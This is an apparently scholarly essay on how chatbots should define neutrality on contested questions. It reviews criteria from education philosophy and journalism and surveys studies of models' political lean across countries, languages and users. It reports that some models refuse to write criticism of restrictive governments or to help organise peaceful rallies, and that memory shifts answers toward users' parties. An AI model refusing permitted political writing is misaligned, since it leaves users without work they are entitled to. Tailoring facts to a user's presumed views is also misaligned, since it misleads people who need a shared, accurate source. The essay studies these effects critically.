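Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, accepts the point about the maths teacher but finds a gap in the other half of Hand's argument. Evidence can make a belief reasonable even when denying it is also reasonable, so a teacher could persuade pupils of a disputed claim by honest means.

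Tillson still defends the epistemic criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, those on which a mistake could do serious harm. He argues that if doctors were the only people who knew that smoking causes cancer, they would have a duty to tell smokers without waiting to be asked. He also worries that endorsing two claims equally gives pupils equal confidence in both, even when one deserves more than the other, as with the claims that dinosaurs existed and that an asteroid killed them.

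Most people can't assess the evidence on such questions themselves, so Tillson uses consensus among the relevant experts as the test. Anders and Shudak propose a similar "theoretic" criterion, on which an issue is controversial if the authoritative experts cannot agree. Relying on experts makes the epistemic criterion much easier to apply to questions of fact, but it helps less with questions of value, because people also disagree about who the experts are.

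*Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) warns that teachers may misjudge a controversial standard as uncontroversial. Hand's treatment of homosexuality illustrates the problem. He examines three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, finds none rationally defensible, and concludes that the question is settled. His conclusion may well be right, but a religious parent who thinks one of the arguments succeeds will also reject his classification of the question as settled. Applying the epistemic criterion to a question of values can therefore require winning the moral argument first.

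In *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, Gregory thinks that the usual methods of directive teaching make rational persuasion difficult and may even defeat it. He wants teachers to concentrate on how to form and test beliefs. Tillson answers that this is too demanding for teachers and pupils. If a class discussion leads pupils to doubt special relativity, they most likely haven't understood it.

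Neutral behaviour is also hard to specify. Hand defines directive teaching by the teacher's intention, but Tillson objects that two teachers with different intentions could act in the same way. He looks at what pupils can observe, such as whether the teacher marks an answer wrong or says "that's right" before moving on. Even raising a question can suggest doubt. A chatbot that correctly says vaccines don't cause autism, then adds that some people disagree, may also suggest doubt.

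### Three questions under three criteria

| Question | Behavioural criterion | Political criterion | Epistemic criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is human activity warming the climate? | Open | No verdict | Settled |
| Should the government tax carbon? | Open | Open | Open |
| Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs? | Open | No verdict | Open, for moderate rises |

The criteria differ most on what is causing climate change. The behavioural criterion would require a chatbot to present two sides because the public disagrees. If its answers matched the survey, almost three in ten would attribute the warming mostly to nature, and if they were split evenly, half would. Under the epistemic criterion, the chatbot would instead follow expert judgement, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called human influence on the climate unequivocal in 2021. The political criterion doesn't settle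 the question because basic rights have no bearing on what is heating the atmosphere.

The positions of public institutions are an unstable test of whether a question has more than one side. The US Environmental Protection Agency found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and in 2025, under President Trump, it proposed to withdraw the finding.

The carbon tax counts as an open question under all three criteria, so a developer could use even-handedness, equal approval or public opinion as the reference point. But parts of the question are factual and need a different reference point, such as whether the tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards. Sapienza and Zingales found that economists almost unanimously think it does. A fair answer can report this as the experts' view and give balanced treatment to the remaining questions, such as who should bear the cost and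 whether to trust the government with the revenue.

The minimum wage is the hardest of the three for the rule about facts and values. Whether raising it reduces employment is a factual question, so the rule makes expert judgement the reference point, but the experts disagree. In 2013 the University of Chicago asked its panel of leading economists whether a federal minimum of $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third agreed, about a third disagreed, and about a quarter were uncertain. A chatbot should therefore reflect the spread of expert opinion, including the uncertainty. This resembles an even split, but because the disagreement is about facts, better studies should change the balance. They needn't change how a chatbot treats a disagreement about fairness.

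### How journalists draw the line

Reporters have to decide within hours whether a story needs a second side. Daniel Hallin described how they do it in *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), his study of American coverage of Vietnam. He pictured three nested regions. In the sphere of consensus, at the centre, journalists feel free to celebrate shared values and see no need for an opposing view. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, which surrounds it, they try to be objective and balanced. The sphere of deviance, outside both, contains people and ideas that journalists ignore, mock or expose.

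Hallin argues that journalists mostly treat a question as open to debate when mainstream politicians and officials disagree about it. While politicians and officials largely agreed about the Vietnam War, reporters treated it as a national effort and its opponents as deviant. As more of them turned against the war in the late 1960s, criticism of it entered what Hallin calls the sphere of legitimate controversy.

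This is close to a behavioural criterion that counts disagreement among politicians instead of the public. It also fits the shift towards balanced climate stories that Boykoff and Boykoff found.

Hallin was describing journalism, not recommending a rule. If his description were adopted as a rule, a political party could turn a settled factual question into an open one just by disputing it, or keep a serious moral question closed by agreeing with its rivals. A training corpus adds another problem because it mixes articles from times when different questions were considered open.

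Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy nevertheless give political disagreement some weight in *The Political Classroom* (2015). Their criterion of political authenticity is whether an issue is being debated in public life, for example in elections, legislatures and courts. *Demokratieerziehung und die Kontroverse über Kontroversitätsgebote*, a German article on democratic education, concludes that both this criterion and the epistemic one need revising and supplementing.

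### Partisan facts

When a factual question becomes partisan, heated argument can make the answer seem doubtful. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as summarised by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, distinguishes disputes between experts and the public from disputes among experts. A dispute between experts and the public can be persistent, emotional and important even though the experts agree, while a dispute solely among experts may attract no public interest.

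A chatbot can say that climate scientists agree about the cause of global warming and, separately, that Americans disagree about it. The first statement rests on scientific evidence and the second on a poll. Merging them into "the causes of climate change are debated" would be true of the public but misleading about the science.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) gave three models signs that the user was sceptical of science, and none moved towards false balance. Llama asserted the scientific consensus more, with its score for such language rising from 0.066 to 0.185, while Mistral's answers didn't reliably change. This is encouraging about accuracy, but a model that becomes more insistent with sceptics is still treating users differently, and it may also persuade those sceptics less.

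### Questions that already take a side

"Why does the city punish drivers for going to work?" contains an opinion about the car charge. Other questions contain a false statement. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) compares direct political questions, which test whether a model can give the correct fact, with loaded ones, which test whether it corrects a user's false belief. In one example, Llama answered as if the user's false belief were true.

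Goldfarb and colleagues class both false premises and pejorative wording as loaded prompts, but the two need different treatment. A chatbot can cite evidence to correct a false premise, but not to show that "punish" is the wrong word for a charge, because that word expresses the user's judgement. The best it can do is answer in plainer terms, though even plain terms can be partisan, as "estate tax" and "death tax" are.

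Rewriting a question can also change how many sides it seems to have. *MillStone* (2025) lists non-neutral prompts from an earlier dataset, including "Is Evolution a proven theory?" and "Is Affirmative Action a form of reverse discrimination?" Its neutral templates name two opposing positions, swap their order between versions, and can require the model to pick one. This is a sensible way to keep the wording from favouring one answer on affirmative action, but on evolution it would make denial seem more credible than the evidence allows.

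### When researchers disagree

Rucker distinguishes complicated problems from complex ones. Experts know how to solve a complicated problem, even if it baffles everyone else, but nobody has a rule that picks out a single correct answer to a complex one. He would teach complicated problems directively, guiding students to the answer, and complex ones non-directively, as long as the competing positions respect other people's freedom. The cause of global warming is a complicated problem, while the effect of the minimum wage on jobs looks complex.

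In a 1994 study, David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania. They found no job losses. David Neumark and William Wascher re-examined the comparison using payroll records and reported in 2000 that New Jersey employment had fallen relative to Pennsylvania. An honest summary has to explain this disagreement and include which result more economists believe.

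Whether raising the minimum wage would destroy jobs is an open question only within a certain range, since a minimum of $100 an hour plainly would. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office examined a proposal to raise the minimum to $15 by 2025. Its median estimate was a loss of 1.3 million jobs, with a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between about zero and 3.7 million. The same proposal would have raised the pay of 17 million workers. Better evidence could narrow the range of estimated job losses, but it couldn't determine how many higher wages would justify one lost job.

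### How developers and researchers sort questions

Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". This rightly allows that some factual questions are open and some moral ones are settled, but it doesn't specify whose consensus counts. The cause of global warming, for example, is settled among experts but not among the public. One of the character traits that Anthropic has used in training is closer to Hand's view, since it concerns issues on which "reasonable people can disagree". Another names topics, including abortion rights, gun control and immigration. OpenAI's test has a similar gap, because its grader has to decide which perspectives are legitimate.

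For consistency training, Phan and colleagues chose topics that divide left from right and on which "people have strong opposing views". Their filter accepts climate policy but rejects pure science with no policy dimension. The cause of global warming is hard to classify because it is a scientific question with obvious consequences for policy.

Mixing the criteria can produce contradictory instructions. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) has annotators label an issue "Consensus" if law, science or ethical convention allows a high degree of agreement, and "Pluralism" if differences in stance, belief or interests may lead to opposite conclusions. Human-caused warming seems to satisfy both definitions. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) presents a dataset of tweets about immigration and Covid. After repeated discussion, its annotation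 team defined controversial content as content that could influence opinions, perceptions or behaviour. That definition would include a true statement about vaccine safety.

Tests of hedging also depend on sorting questions in advance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses an auditing model to look for topics on which another model states disputed claims as fact. The audit is based on the assumption that a well-calibrated model hedges on contested topics at least 67% of the time. The auditor chooses the topics itself, with seed oils and the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations as examples. If it wrongly counts a settled question as contested, it will penalise a model for giving a straight answer.

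Some evidence suggests that models themselves sort questions by topic. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) asked models for yes-or-no answers with brief explanations, and they nearly always complied. The rate of balanced answers never exceeded 11% for any combination of topic, model and setting, and was usually zero. The exceptions were LGBT rights and abortion, where models tended to avoid a direct answer. The paper suggests that developers may have hard-coded this caution, though ordinary post-training could also have produced it. None of the three criteria easily explains why these two topics should be open and the others closed. People disagree about many other subjects, and Hand would count at least some questions about homosexuality as settled.

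## Whose centre: country, language and user

Whether the centre is defined by the public, experts or opposing sides, it depends on the place chosen. Suppose that 45% of a city's adults support the car charge, but support is 57% in the inner districts, where 40% of adults live, and 37% in the outer ones. A model that favours the charge in 60% of its answers is 3 points above support in the inner districts and 23 points above support in the outer ones. A model that reproduces its corpus avoids the choice of place only by accepting the centre of whichever population wrote the text. For a chatbot with users all over the world, the possible centres are much further apart than those of two parts of one city.

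### The middle of Swedish politics

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models on writing tasks in Swedish in the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election, when eight parties sat in parliament. They took 97 policy proposals from voting-advice questionnaires, which match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They paired each proposal with 77 tasks, such as speeches, blog posts and policy briefs, in neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions, and collected 148,302 responses.

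Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against it). A model's position on an issue was its average label on the neutral versions. The questionnaires supplied each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, so the researchers could calculate

distance = average over 97 issues of |model's position − party's position|

The table gives the distances to five of the parties, from left to right. Lower numbers are closer.

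| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Centre Party | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

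The centre-left Social Democrats were the nearest party to all six models, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that none of the models can be said to support a party and that they tend to land near the centre of Swedish politics.

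Grok, the exception, was practically as close to the centre-right Moderates as to the Social Democrats, and closer than the other models to the nationalist Sweden Democrats. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, 11 of its texts argued only for the change, one mostly for, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, while 25 were neutral and three were refusals. On a scale from −2 (only against) to +2 (only for), excluding refusals, its average was −0.46, compared with +0.83 for the other five models. It also favoured making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the others were almost neutral (−0.03). Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects these differences with Elon Musk's stated wish for Grok to be closer to his own views.

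The finding about the other five models is weaker than it looks, because a model can score in the middle without producing centrist text. If it wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue, it would always score 0. No party ever scores 0, so the model would be between 1 and 2 points from all of them, as every model in the study was. Its nearest party would be whichever answered the questionnaires least emphatically. This matters most for GPT, which wrote mainly neutral text on 77 of the 107 issues.

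The neutral prompts also seem to have encouraged agreement. One example asks for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is only one side of the argument. In the neutral version, no model mostly opposed any proposal. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals point in opposite political directions. A model that argues for every proposal it receives will score near the middle if the questionnaires balance left-wing and right-wing proposals. Bruinsma and colleagues had also not finished checking Gemini's labels against human ones.

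### The same answers in the United States

These texts would be rated differently against a different centre. One of the Swedish proposals would transfer public healthcare from the regional governments that already run it to central government. But an American grader would probably place an essay in favour of it well to the left of most Democrats.

The shift sometimes goes the other way. Sweden already pays for children to attend privately run schools, so a text that defends that system is fairly ordinary there. In the United States, the same arguments would support school vouchers, which are mainly a Republican cause. A developer therefore can't convert Swedish scores into American ones by subtracting a constant. Each issue needs its own American midpoint, and some issues, such as whether to adopt the euro, don't have one.

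Some evidence comes from a similar study of American politics, in which Bruinsma and colleagues report that all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the models look more central in Sweden because Swedish politics is generally further left. That is plausible, but the number of parties matters too. With two parties, a model slightly left of the midpoint is automatically nearer to the left-wing one, whereas with eight it may be nearest to a party in the middle. The two studies also used different languages and issues, so they don't show how much a different centre alone would change a score.

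### Naming a country or changing the language

Developers might hope that a model would adjust to its users' country without being told how. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic tested this on one of the company's early models. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from international surveys into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. They compared the model's answers with people's much as OpinionQA had done, but separately for each country. For a model's distribution P and a country's distribution Q, the measure was

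similarity = 1 − √JSD(P, Q)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Rozado later used to compare vocabularies. With base-2 logarithms, the similarity ranges from 0 when the distributions have no answer in common to 1 when they are identical.

Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the model's similarity score would be about 0.55 with Americans and 0.22 with Russians. Across all the questions, its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

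The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers moved closer to that country's, but sometimes they reflected a stereotype. About 31% of Russians considered sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable and 42% considered it acceptable. Answering as a Russian, the model gave these options probabilities of 74% and 0.5%, which fits the country's reputation for conservatism but greatly overstates disapproval.

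Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish worked no better. Even when the questions were in Russian, the model's answers stayed closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian opinion. Durmus and colleagues did not claim that a model should match opinion in its user's country, and they acknowledged that a national average hides disagreement within the country.

Newer models do respond to the language of the prompt, but this does not make them representative of that language's speakers. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages for one side, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. A program converted the passages into lists of numbers and found the direction that best separated the two sides. The researchers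 then measured where the neutral passages fell along that direction and called this position the neutral point.

About 88% of the variation in the scores came from differences between individual passages, mostly because of how the researchers worded the request. Of the remaining 12%, language and its interaction with topic accounted for 62%, topic alone for 26%, and everything involving the choice of model for 12%. So changing the language moved the neutral point more than changing the model did. The average pattern of ten models predicted the eleventh's fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61.

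No language had a consistent lean across topics, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by applying the same correction to every answer in, for example, Thai. Amayuelas and colleagues also found that the pattern matched known differences in cultural values no better than chance. This fits the older GlobalOpinionQA result that asking in another language may change the answer without bringing it closer to what speakers of that language think.

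The neutral point has a limitation, because it is measured relative to each model's own passages for and against a policy. Suppose that, on some common scale, a model's English passages average +8 for a policy and −8 against it, and its neutral passages average 0, which is the midpoint. If its Thai passages average +8 and −4, the midpoint is +2, so neutral passages that still average 0 appear to lean against the policy, even though the only change is that the model opposes it less forcefully. The wording of the translations may also matter, since the researchers used a single set. Swapping one near-synonym for another in the prompts moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model.

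Amayuelas and colleagues also had a judge model grade 12,318 pairs of opposing passages using Anthropic's paired-prompts method. The judge failed 14.5% of the pairs, and all 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. When models gave the two sides unequal help, they gave more to the side arguing in favour 11.5 times as often as to the side arguing against. In every language, they hedged more in passages against a position. The models whose neutral points shifted most with language tended to be less even-handed (a correlation of −0.65), though with 11 models the true figure could be anywhere from −0.90 to −0.08. The failure rate depends heavily on the judge, since another judge passed 97.2% of the pairs.

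### Where critics can publish

Local text is a poor guide to local opinion in a country that punishes critics. If two leaders govern equally badly but only one jails journalists, the web will probably contain less domestic criticism of that one. A model that matched that text would be more critical of leaders whose critics can publish freely, even when other leaders deserve as much criticism.

A July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, seemed to show this happening. Euronews summarised the result in its headline, *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026). The study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), compared five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK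 and the US). The Board asked ten models, in English, for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in each place. The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

That is a large gap, but it concerns willingness to write criticism on request, and several details suggest that missing criticism in the corpus is not the main cause:

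- Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused almost equally for both groups (23% and 24%). Models trained on broadly similar web text should have shown more similar gaps if the text were responsible.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places, although people in Taiwan can criticise their government freely.
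- When models gave opinions, they were *less* likely to say that people should support the restrictive governments.
- Models were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, but 57% of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% of similar answers about permissive places.

All this looks more like caution learned in post-training than admiration learned from censored text. English text also contains plenty of criticism of the Chinese and Saudi governments by people living elsewhere. The Board says it cannot determine the causes, which may include training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions. It also didn't measure how much criticism each leader deserved, so we can't tell from its results whether the criticism reflects what a leader deserved or what people were free to publish.

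Deliberate restrictions probably affect some models' responses. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models identical political requests set in China, a foreign country or an invented one. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the setting was China. They also often refused to help organise peaceful rallies in support of the government. A shortage of criticism in the training text would not easily explain those refusals, but they are consistent with Chinese censorship, which has long targeted collective action more than opinion.

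Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence, in *State media control influences large language models*, that state control of the media can affect models through their training text. They found that 1.64% of the documents in the Chinese part of a public training corpus shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would still leave most of the copied text.

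They then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on additional Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and general Chinese web text had smaller effects. Because the experiment changed the training data, it could show an effect on the model's opinions, which Ceron and colleagues' correlations between corpora and models could not.

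Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models gave more favourable answers about the government in that language where the state had more control over the media. The cross-country result is only a correlation, but it suggests that the Oversight Board's English prompts were poorly suited to detecting the effect of censored text.

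Independent public broadcasters also supply a shrinking share of web text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, studied state media in English web crawls, including public broadcasters such as the BBC. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025, mainly because the independent outlets' share of the whole crawl fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The controlled outlets' share rose only slightly, from about 0.14% to 0.18%, and state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Li and colleagues attribute the recent fall to publishers that block crawlers. State media make up a far larger share of the text in some languages. They supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a multilingual corpus, and more than half of those state-media pages came from controlled outlets.

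A developer who sets a separate centre for each country would import these distortions. Polls may not help much, because people who fear punishment have reason to hide their opinions. Expert judgement has the same weakness where universities answer to the government. In such countries, a centre based on outside evidence or the views of emigrants may be more accurate, but it would no longer be the local public's centre.

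### A centre for each user

The centre can also be that of a single user. Chatbots increasingly remember earlier conversations, which may state or suggest a user's politics. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, tested whether this memory affects political answers. In the last days before the American midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension submitted each question four times through a participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which had used memory.

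Asking twice in each setting was sensible, since ChatGPT seldom gives the same answer twice. Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers in the same setting did. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's party. The judges found only two explicit endorsements in 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on.

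The average shift is small, less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. If the ratings followed a bell curve, memory would raise the share of a partisan's answers that fall on their own side of the no-memory average from 50% to about 54%. Individual answers could move much further. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it. The project calls its results preliminary, and they cover only one chatbot, a few days and people willing to install the extension.

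There is a reasonable case for letting the reference point follow the user. Someone in Stockholm who asks about tax needs the Swedish parties' positions, not the American ones. A voter who says she cares most about the cost of living is asking for an answer that depends on her values, and a model that ignored them would be less useful without being fairer. A model that doesn't adapt also gives everyone the developer's default, which in the early Anthropic model was closest to opinion in a few mostly Western countries. Memory can even reduce a slant. An Ohio Republican who asked about the Senate race and prescription drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it.

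These arguments are strongest when the user has supplied the information for that purpose, and much weaker when the model infers the user's party from old conversations. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) warns that a model's picture of its user often follows stereotypes, and that the user may not know it exists. A farmer who has asked only about crop insurance might get answers meant for a typical rural Republican, but someone who chooses a conservative model from a menu at least knows which slant to allow for.

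Following the user is hardest to defend on questions of fact. The Princeton researchers asked, for example, how tariffs had affected the country, and the effect of tariffs does not depend on who asks. Yet they found that memory changed the slant most for questions about news. Two neighbours could receive different selections of accurate facts and each conclude that the other was misinformed. This would defeat one of Stray and colleagues' main purposes for neutrality, giving people who disagree a shared source. It could also make each neighbour more certain, as chatbots that validated people's beliefs did in the sycophancy experiments.

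A user's location and stated priorities can shape an answer without changing the facts it reports. The model could tell a farmer what tariffs have done to crop prices and a carmaker what they have done to steel prices, then give both the same estimate of the effect on the whole economy. To check that the estimates match, researchers have to test user accounts with real histories, because a test that starts every conversation from a blank account will miss any slant that depends on the model's memory of the user.
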